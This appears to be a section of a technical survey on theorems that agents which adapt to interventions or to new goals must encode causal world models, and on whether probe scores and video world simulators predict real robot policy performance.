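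## What theorems say about agents that adapt

Song and Cai gave agents a correct causal model and measured whether it helped. Richens and Everitt instead consider an agent that already does well across a large range of changes to its environment. They show that the agent must have learned a causal model, because they can reconstruct the model from its decisions alone.

### Regret and recovery

In this setting, the agent makes one decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the best possible expected reward minus its own expected reward. If the best decision earns 1 point 80% of the time and the agent's decision earns it 75% of the time, the regret is 0.05.

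The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to 1, adding 2 to it, or turning every "yes" into "no". A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with known probabilities. A tester can define these changes without knowing the causal structure, whereas an instruction such as "make Y depend on X" would create a loop if Y already affects X.

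Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- **Exact recovery:** If the agent's decisions are optimal under every mixture of local interventions, they determine the causal graph and its probabilities for all variables that affect the reward, directly or indirectly.
- **Approximate recovery:** If the regret is never more than δ, the decisions determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the error bound on its probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack weak causal links.
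- **The converse:** Anyone with the true causal model can calculate optimal decisions for any reward based on its variables, under an even wider class of interventions. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

The first two hold for almost all environments. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, one variable might change the spread of another but not its average, when the reward depends only on the average.

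### Reading a probability from a bet

A decision reveals which option the agent prefers, but not by how much. The proof solves this problem by finding the point at which the agent switches from one option to the other.

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1, with no hidden common cause. The agent sees neither and earns 1 point for guessing Y correctly. The tester wants to know p, the probability P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The tester tells the agent that X will be 1 and that, with probability q, something will also force Y to 0. Y is then 1 with probability (1 − q) × p. If p is above one half, an optimal agent guesses 1 when q is 0, guesses 0 when q is 1, and switches when the two guesses are equally good:

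(1 − q) × p = ½, so p = 1 / (2 × (1 − q))

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p is 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The tester then repeats this with X = 0. If the agent's first guess is now 0, the tester has to force Y to 1 instead. If the agent switches at q = 0.286, P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) is 1 / (2 × 0.714), or 0.7, so Y = 1 has a probability of 0.3. Changing X from 0 to 1 raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.8, so X affects Y.

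To test the other direction, the tester sets Y and has the agent guess X, which requires a reward that depends on X. An agent rewarded only for guessing Y doesn't need to learn whether Y affects X, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its decisions reveal whether it does. In Richens and Everitt's worked example, the reward depends on both variables.

The procedure is an ideal counterfactual probe, and it is more sensitive than comparing a single pair of guesses. If the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.6, the agent would guess 1 for both values of X, and that comparison would suggest that X has no effect. The switching points would reveal the effect because they would differ, at 0.375 and 0.167.

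With an imperfect agent, the switch can come too early or too late. For p = 0.8, the possible errors are:

| Regret allowed | Agent may switch at q between | Tester's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 and 0.406 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.313 and 0.438 | 0.73 to 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 and 0.500 | 0.67 to 1.00 |

### How demanding the assumptions are

The theorems assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. Knowing the change only makes the task easier, so an agent that needs a causal model when it knows the change also needs one when it doesn't. However, the agent must have some evidence about q to switch at the right value of q.

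These theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its reward. This holds for prediction and classification, but not for a robot that moves objects. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents whose actions affect their environment must also have learned its causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts.

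The hardest condition to meet is the range of changes the agent must handle. A yes/no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to "yes", set it to "no", or flip it. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, even without mixtures. Some of these combinations change variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can handle fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

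It is also hard to check that an agent's regret is low. A tester would need to know the best possible reward under each intervention, which usually requires the causal model the procedure is supposed to recover. In the example, someone who set X to 1 many times to score the agent's guesses could estimate the probability directly by counting how often Y was 1. Without such a check, the switching point shows only the probability the agent acts on, which may be wrong. That is still useful for studying the agent rather than the environment.

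The theorems don't imply that an agent that fails to adapt lacks a causal model. It might have an accurate one but plan badly or pursue a different goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Richens and Everitt count generation as a decision, provided that the outputs don't end up in the training data, so the theorems would cover a video generator that predicted well under every intervention. The generators in *What-If World* often failed when the road or an object's mass changed, so we can't use the theorems to infer what they have learned.

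The theorems imply limits on what training can achieve. The film crew's clips don't show whether speed influenced the choice of mass or mass determined speed, so no model trained only on them, however large, can be reliable under every intervention on both variables.

### New goals in the same environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. Here, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

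A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to this depth with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate of each P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

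The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a stiff button works with probability 0.3. A robot must press it 50 times, and its first action commits it to either at most r presses working or more than r working. For small r, the second outcome is more likely. An optimal robot switches to the first when r reaches 15, and 15/50 recovers the button's probability of 0.3. This goal has a depth of 101, with one step for the opening choice and two for each press.

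For this button, the error bound is 0.068 if the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101. If it achieves only 10%, the bound rises to 0.205, but it falls to 0.065 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if its success rate stays above a fixed fraction of the best on very deep goals. The bound is less informative for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound at depth 101 and 90% of the best possible rate is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the conditions and encode almost nothing about rare accidents.

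The result doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Such an agent only needs to know which button is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent's choices are perfect, they need not reveal anything about the size of the probabilities.

This exception depends on which choices the tester can offer. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) adds a choice between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds. Suppose the lotteries have winning chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An agent that prefers the event to the first seven lotteries but not to the last three acts as if the event's probability is between 65% and 75%. The value q serves the same purpose in the earlier example, so one decision was enough there. Nayebi's result also requires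 only low average regret, so the agent may fail badly on some bets.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the argument still works for agents that choose partly at random if δ is below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent can reach at least half the best possible success rate without knowing P if it tosses a coin to choose between the two outcomes and then does its best to achieve the chosen one. The paper also extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) does the same for partly observed environments that restart, which lets a tester question the agent repeatedly from similar situations.

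A model of this kind contains less causal information than the one in the earlier theorems. Suppose each state is a ball's mass and speed. An agent could know how likely every combination is after each of its actions without knowing whether mass affects speed or speed affects mass. It could pursue any goal using its own actions, but would not know what to expect if someone else changed the mass. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Nayebi proves that strict counterfactuals require still more knowledge.

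### Working out the rules from experience

In both sets of theorems, the agent starts with information about what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that know their goal but have to infer the rules of the environment from what happens to them.

Suppose an agent can reach the same place in two environments, but the same goal requires a different action there in each. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive with different memories, because otherwise it would act the same way. Yamin and colleagues calculate the minimum difference. Say the agent always reaches the place, the wrong action there loses 1 point, and the agent's average loss is at most 0.05 in each environment. If later rewards aren't discounted, the distributions of its memory states must differ by at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9, on a scale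 where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether to go to the upper or lower end, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The table shows how often agents succeeded and how accurately a linear readout of their hidden states could tell which controls were in effect:

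| Agent | Success | Readout, first arrival at the fork | Readout, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |
| No memory, but knows the controls | 100% | not reported | not reported |

An agent without memory could get 50% by always choosing the same direction, but this one often stayed at the fork until time ran out. The agents with memory can't be ranked reliably because each score comes from only eight training runs. The high readout scores are unsurprising, since an agent that remembers pressing "up" and moving down has all the information it needs.

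The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this experiment. It compares the agent's reward with the best possible reward for someone who knows the rules from the start. The corridor contains no clue about the controls, so no agent can have memories that depend on them when it first reaches the fork, and none can meet the theorem's standard. The later visits still illustrate the idea behind the theorem.

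A second theorem gives conditions under which the memory also reveals how the environment responds to each action. The main condition is that the memory suffices to predict the value of special one-step goals, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. In ForkWorld, a small network predicted the next position at the fork from the first recurrent agent's memory. It was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always predicting the most common position.

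### Recoverable from behaviour, represented inside

A tester can calculate a probability from an agent's decisions even if the agent never does. For example, in a table that lists the best guess for every value of q, the entries change from 1 to 0 at q = 0.375. A reader can work out the probability of 0.8 from that change, even though 0.8 appears nowhere in the table. Richens and Everitt are careful to call the agent's decisions and a causal model "informationally equivalent". Richens and colleagues likewise caution that they prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

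A network computes its decisions from its hidden states, so those states must contain any information that the decisions reveal, but this doesn't settle what form the information takes. Nayebi proves a more specific result about memory. Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after another. An agent with the same memory in both cases has to bet the same way, so it wins 90% of the time in one case and 10% in the other, although it could have won 90% of the time in both. A successful agent's memory must therefore distinguish the two histories. The table could also pass this test if it had separate entries for them.

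The size of the table is a better argument against the idea that the network uses a lookup table. Ten yes/no variables would require more than a million entries, before counting any mixtures. If a network saw only a small fraction of these cases in training and gets the rest right, it can't be looking up memorised answers, and it probably calculates them from something more compact. But this argument depends on how the network was trained, which the theorems leave out by design.

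Editing a network's hidden states could provide more direct evidence. Suppose a researcher finds where the network seems to store the probability of 0.8 and changes it to 0.6. The agent should then switch its guess at q = 0.167 instead of 0.375, and its decisions in other tasks that depend on Y should change to match. If the agent used a table instead, the researcher would have to edit every affected entry separately.

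### Applying the procedures to real systems

Because these procedures use only an agent's decisions, outsiders could in principle apply them to closed models. So far, the published tests have been much simpler. Richens and Everitt recovered causal models in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes/no variables. Richens and colleagues used an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that the procedure can work even when agents are not fully competent. Nayebi suggests that bets against lotteries might work for the most advanced agents in open-ended settings, but doesn't test this.

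A tester could not verify that such an agent has low regret under every relevant change. Richens and colleagues describe a weaker assumption, that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model. Under this assumption, their procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

A tester could partly check this assumption by changing the rewards. In the betting example, suppose a correct guess of 1 earns 2 points and a correct guess of 0 still earns 1. An agent that acts on a probability of 0.8 should then switch at q = 0.583 instead of 0.375. If the two switching points imply clearly different probabilities, the agent isn't acting optimally on a single model. For a language model, the tester would also have to leave the probability out of the prompt, since the model could otherwise calculate the answer from the stated figures, as it can in CLadder. The tester could,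 for example, use a blicket detector that turns on only 80% of the time when the right object is on it, so that the agent has to learn the probability from its own experiments before betting.

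## Do probe results predict behaviour in new conditions?

Probe results could support three kinds of prediction. The easiest is how a model will respond to new variants of the same test, such as whether a model that responds correctly to 1 kg and 3 kg balls will also respond correctly to 4 kg and 5 kg balls. A tester can check this by holding back some variants, ideally ones outside the range of the rest.

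It is harder to predict success on a different task, such as whether a video model that passes collision probes can help a robot decide how hard to push. Showing that a probe can do this requires scores on both tasks from many models, and evidence that the probe scores improve predictions based on the models' size or general quality.

A tester may also want to know what a system will do when it fails. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level when it missed the coin. To show that a probe can predict such behaviour, the tester has to write down the prediction in advance and compare it with what the system does.

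### What observed behaviour can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer could predict about an agent in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. They assume the agent acts as if it had a structural causal model, which may differ from the true one. This model must give the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the familiar environment, a condition they call grounding. In the new environment, the agent picks whichever decision its model rates highest. The observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has seen the results of every decision.

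In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with A, and all recover with B. The AI will then treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

The answer isn't necessarily B, because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond with good blood pressure. B's known advantage is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 recoveries per patient. If the AI predicts that the other 60% would recover only with A, B's overall advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If it predicts that they would recover only with B, the advantage is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the observations. With the new drug, one predicts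 recovery rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, and the other predicts 80% for A and 40% for B.

The result depends on how common the new condition was among the original patients. If more than two thirds of them had had good blood pressure, and recovery rates were the same, B's advantage would be positive in every model that fits the data, and the observer could rule out A.

Weaker assumptions widen the range:

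| What the observer can assume | B's advantage according to the AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets good blood pressure | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The same, but the AI pursues a substitute goal, which it meets in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The share with good blood pressure rises to 90%, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1 |
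| Blood pressure changes in some unknown way | −1 to 1 |

The last range is useless because it would be the same whatever the observer had seen. The range is just as wide if the observer doesn't know how the AI's real goal relates to recovery. Someone who had watched the CoinRun agent only in its training levels would have had this problem.

Observing a grounded agent in more environments narrows the range, as does knowing more about the causal structure. This is a reason to probe the variables likely to change in use. The bounds don't apply directly to most of the video generators discussed earlier, because a model that gets stopping distances wrong on ice may not be grounded even in familiar conditions.

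### Agreement between tests

Xie and colleagues compared their combined *YoCausal* ranking of video models with several other rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| *YoCausal* ranking compared with | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.69 | 0.009 |
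| Release date | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| *LikePhys* | 0.51 | 0.047 |
| People's ranking of generated videos | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The *LikePhys* result means the two tests agree on about three quarters of pairs. The zero for aesthetic quality suggests that *YoCausal* doesn't simply favour models that make attractive videos. But *YoCausal* and *LikePhys* may agree because both compare denoising losses, or because larger models do better on both.

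The ranking by people is more relevant to behaviour because they judged how plausible the causes and effects were in videos the models generated. Xie and colleagues argue that the true correlation is higher than 0.33, since people tend to confuse visual quality with causal correctness. They may be right, but with a p-value of 0.47, the result doesn't establish a link between a model's surprise at reversed videos and the causal plausibility of the videos it generates.

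In *CRONOS*, models with higher success rates tended to be less sensitive to changes in the scene, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Begiristain and colleagues calculated this from 12 combinations of model and input type, with four models appearing twice. Both measures come from the same clips and largely the same quality scores, so a strong correlation is not surprising. MiniMax-H3, the most successful model, was an exception because it was highly sensitive to changes of viewpoint and scene.

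A probe is useful for forecasting only if it predicts something that simpler scores miss. In *What-If World*, the average scores for single videos and for pairs have a rank correlation of 0.87 across the nine models. The single-video scores alone could therefore have predicted most of the paired ranking. It is still unclear whether the remaining differences matter in use. Cai and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't measure practical usefulness, and they leave the link to deployed performance for future work.

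### Does size help?

The correlation of 0.69 suggests that larger models do better on *YoCausal*. In *CRONOS*, however, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 did worse than the 2-billion-parameter version. Its success rate was 14% compared with 23% when the models received five opening frames, and 8% compared with 12% when they received one.

These findings need not conflict, because the studies address different questions. Xie and colleagues compared models from several developers and years, and the larger models also tend to be newer and to differ in architecture and training data. The two Cosmos2.5 models are much more alike, so comparing them is a better test of size alone, but Begiristain and colleagues caution that this is only one increase in size within one model family. In *YoCausal*, the larger versions of Wan2.1 and CogVideoX did better than the smaller ones on both indices,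 while the larger LTX-Video did worse on both.

The tests also measure different abilities. The larger Cosmos2.5 lost the most on background stability, which fell from 0.77 to 0.55 with five opening frames. Its physical plausibility was similar (0.67 against 0.71), and people rated its motion slightly higher. A model could therefore represent physics as well as a smaller one and still fail more often in *CRONOS* because its backgrounds drift. *YoCausal* would not detect this drift, because models don't generate anything in that test.

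### Forecasting how robots will perform

Robotics offers a more direct test of prediction. A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and instructions into actions. Testing a policy on a real robot is slow, so researchers have started using video models as simulators. The policy outputs an action, the video model generates the next frames, and the policy uses those frames to produce its next action. Researchers can rank policies correctly this way only if the video model shows how different actions lead to different outcomes, which is also what a counterfactual probe tests.

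Yang reports in *WorldGym* that success rates in such a simulator correlate highly with real ones. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to unfamiliar scenes. The team fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 on robot data and compared its forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

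The researchers created the unfamiliar scenes by using an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object for the robot to handle, then recreated them with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least and the new object most, and real trials confirmed this. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. If this figure comes from four points, one for each kind of change, unrelated predictions and results would correlate at least this strongly about 14% of the time.

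They also report a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. For each condition, we find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these differences across all conditions. If the simulator had swapped just two of four conditions, a score of 0.06 would mean that their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points.

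The simulator was least useful for new objects. All the policies did badly with them, which made it hard to tell the policies apart. In one clip, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The episodes also lasted only eight seconds, so the results provide little evidence about longer tasks.

Some of the forecasts were about how the robot would fail. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a familiar banana instead. In another scene, someone's hand was near a red block, and the robot touched the hand when told to grab the block quickly. It also closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. Choromanski and colleagues used props to recreate the hand and laptop scenes, and the real robot made the same mistakes. These examples show that a simulator can predict a specific failure, but there is no count of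 predicted failures that did not happen on the real robot.

### High correlations and what they hide

Several later simulators have even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which presents the simulator HF-WM, compare their forecasts with results from real robots. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *BWM* (2026) use conventional physics simulators as the reference, which is cheaper but does not show whether the forecasts hold for real robots.

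| Video simulator | Reference | Policies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Real robots | 8 | 0.989 |
| HF-WM | Real robots | 6 | 0.983 |
| *PrimeSim* | Physics simulator | 8 | 0.99 |
| Ctrl-World, tested in *BWM* | Physics simulator | 5 | 0.986 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5, tested in *BWM* | Physics simulator | 5 | 0.483 |

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies' real success rates vary widely. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation will be about 0.97. If their standard deviation is 3 points, the correlation will be about 0.51, even though the simulator is equally accurate. In *PrimeSim*, the policies' success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85%. The study's comparison model had a correlation of 0.91 but underestimated the success rates of the three best policies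 by 12 to 18 points. It would be a poor tool for choosing between two good policies, which developers often need to do.

The errors also vary in direction. The Veo simulator made tasks look too hard, while both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made them look too easy, though that comparison had only five real runs for each policy and task. A developer would need some real trials to correct each simulator's bias.

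A simulator can also become unreliable when its sampling settings change. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compares three robot policies in five video simulators. With only two sampling steps, the simulators trained purely for reconstruction ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order. The simulators trained with an additional temporal objective kept the correct order.

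### Which scores identify a good simulator?

The studies above measure how well simulators forecast, but not whether a probe could have identified the good ones beforehand. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It used simulators submitted by over 100 teams to correlate automatic video scores with human ratings of how well the simulated episodes matched real ones. The correlation was 0.88 for keeping objects stable and 0.84 for following instructions, but −0.45 for keeping the background stable. The paper explains that a completely static video has a perfectly stable background even though it doesn't respond to any action.

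A vision-language model's judgement of physical interactions had a correlation of −0.11 with the human ratings, so benchmarks that rely on such judges may be unreliable. But the human ratings also depend on visual quality, so some of the strong correlations were to be expected. None of the scores compares two actions in the same scene, so the study doesn't test whether counterfactual probes would do better.

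The most direct evidence comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*. Robot recordings mostly show successful attempts, and a simulator trained on them may show an object rising with the gripper even when the gripper has missed it. Li, Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that some would fail, had their simulator generate the results, and rewarded it for videos without visible errors. They tested it on 160 altered movements before and after this training:

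| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Altered movements with interaction errors | 48.12% | 6.25% |
| Overall video score on recorded movements | 72.84 | 72.51 |
| Average error in forecasting policy success (percentage points) | 12.92 | 7.08 |

Before the training, the simulator had the highest score of the six tested on recorded movements, yet almost half of its videos of altered movements contained interaction errors. After the training, the forecasting error fell by almost half, while the score on recorded movements hardly changed. In this case, a test with changed actions revealed a weakness that mattered for forecasting but did not show in that score.

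This is still a single before-and-after comparison, with a physics simulator as the reference. The extra training may have improved the forecasts in ways unrelated to the errors in the probe. The comparison also doesn't show that simulators with better probe scores generally forecast better.

### When the link could break

A probe becomes less informative once developers train on it. Li, Li and colleagues created their test movements by the same method as their training movements, so the fall to 6.25% partly reflects training on that type of change. The better forecasts are some evidence that the simulator also learned something more general. A developer who trained a model directly on the prompt pairs in *What-If World* could raise its score without the model learning anything more general.

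Most probes also cover few variables, and success with one is weak evidence of success with another, as the gap between results for acceleration and mass in *What-If World* shows. Combinations are harder to cover because ten yes/no factors have 1,024 of them, and changing one factor at a time from a single starting scene tests only 11. A model that handles ice and heavy loads separately may fail on a heavily loaded car on ice.

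Finally, a system can pass a probe by using a rule that fails in other conditions. The earlier rule that strikers under 2 kg bounce back, for example, gives the wrong answer when a 4 kg striker hits a 5 kg target. Robot simulators have the same problem. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulation. If objects tend to stick to the simulated gripper, a policy with a poor grip will look better than it is.

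### How to measure predictive value

A direct study would record the size of each simulator in a large group of video simulators, along with its score on single videos and its paired scores for friction, mass and other variables. The researchers would then choose new conditions for real robots, such as a slippery table or a heavier load, and keep these out of all training and tuning. They would run several policies of similar ability in every simulator and on the robots.

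The researchers would try to predict each simulator's error in forecasting how much each change affects success. They would fit one statistical model using the simulator's size and single-video scores, fit another that also uses the paired scores, and compare the two on simulators left out of the fitting. If the paired scores capture causal knowledge, the friction score should predict errors on the slippery table better than the mass score does. If every score predicts every error equally well, the probes are probably measuring the simulator's general quality.

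To study failures, the researchers would record in advance how each simulator shows a policy failing, such as by dropping the object or reaching for the wrong one. They would compare these predictions with the real failures, and with a simple baseline that always guesses the most common failure. They would also need to count the predicted failures that never occur.

Such a study needs many simulators and many real trials of each policy. With 12 simulators, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with about 0.31 for 40 simulators. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 22 percentage points after five real trials and 5 points after 100.

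Correlations alone would not show that improving a probe score improves forecasts. To test that, the researchers could train copies of one simulator with different amounts of data about altered actions, keeping total training constant. They would train another copy only on examples that closely resemble the probe. If that copy's probe score rose but its forecasts for the real robots did not improve, this result would show that the score can improve without the ability it is meant to measure. Kim recommends testing models of this kind on actions and object changes left out of training, and evaluating prediction and control separately.
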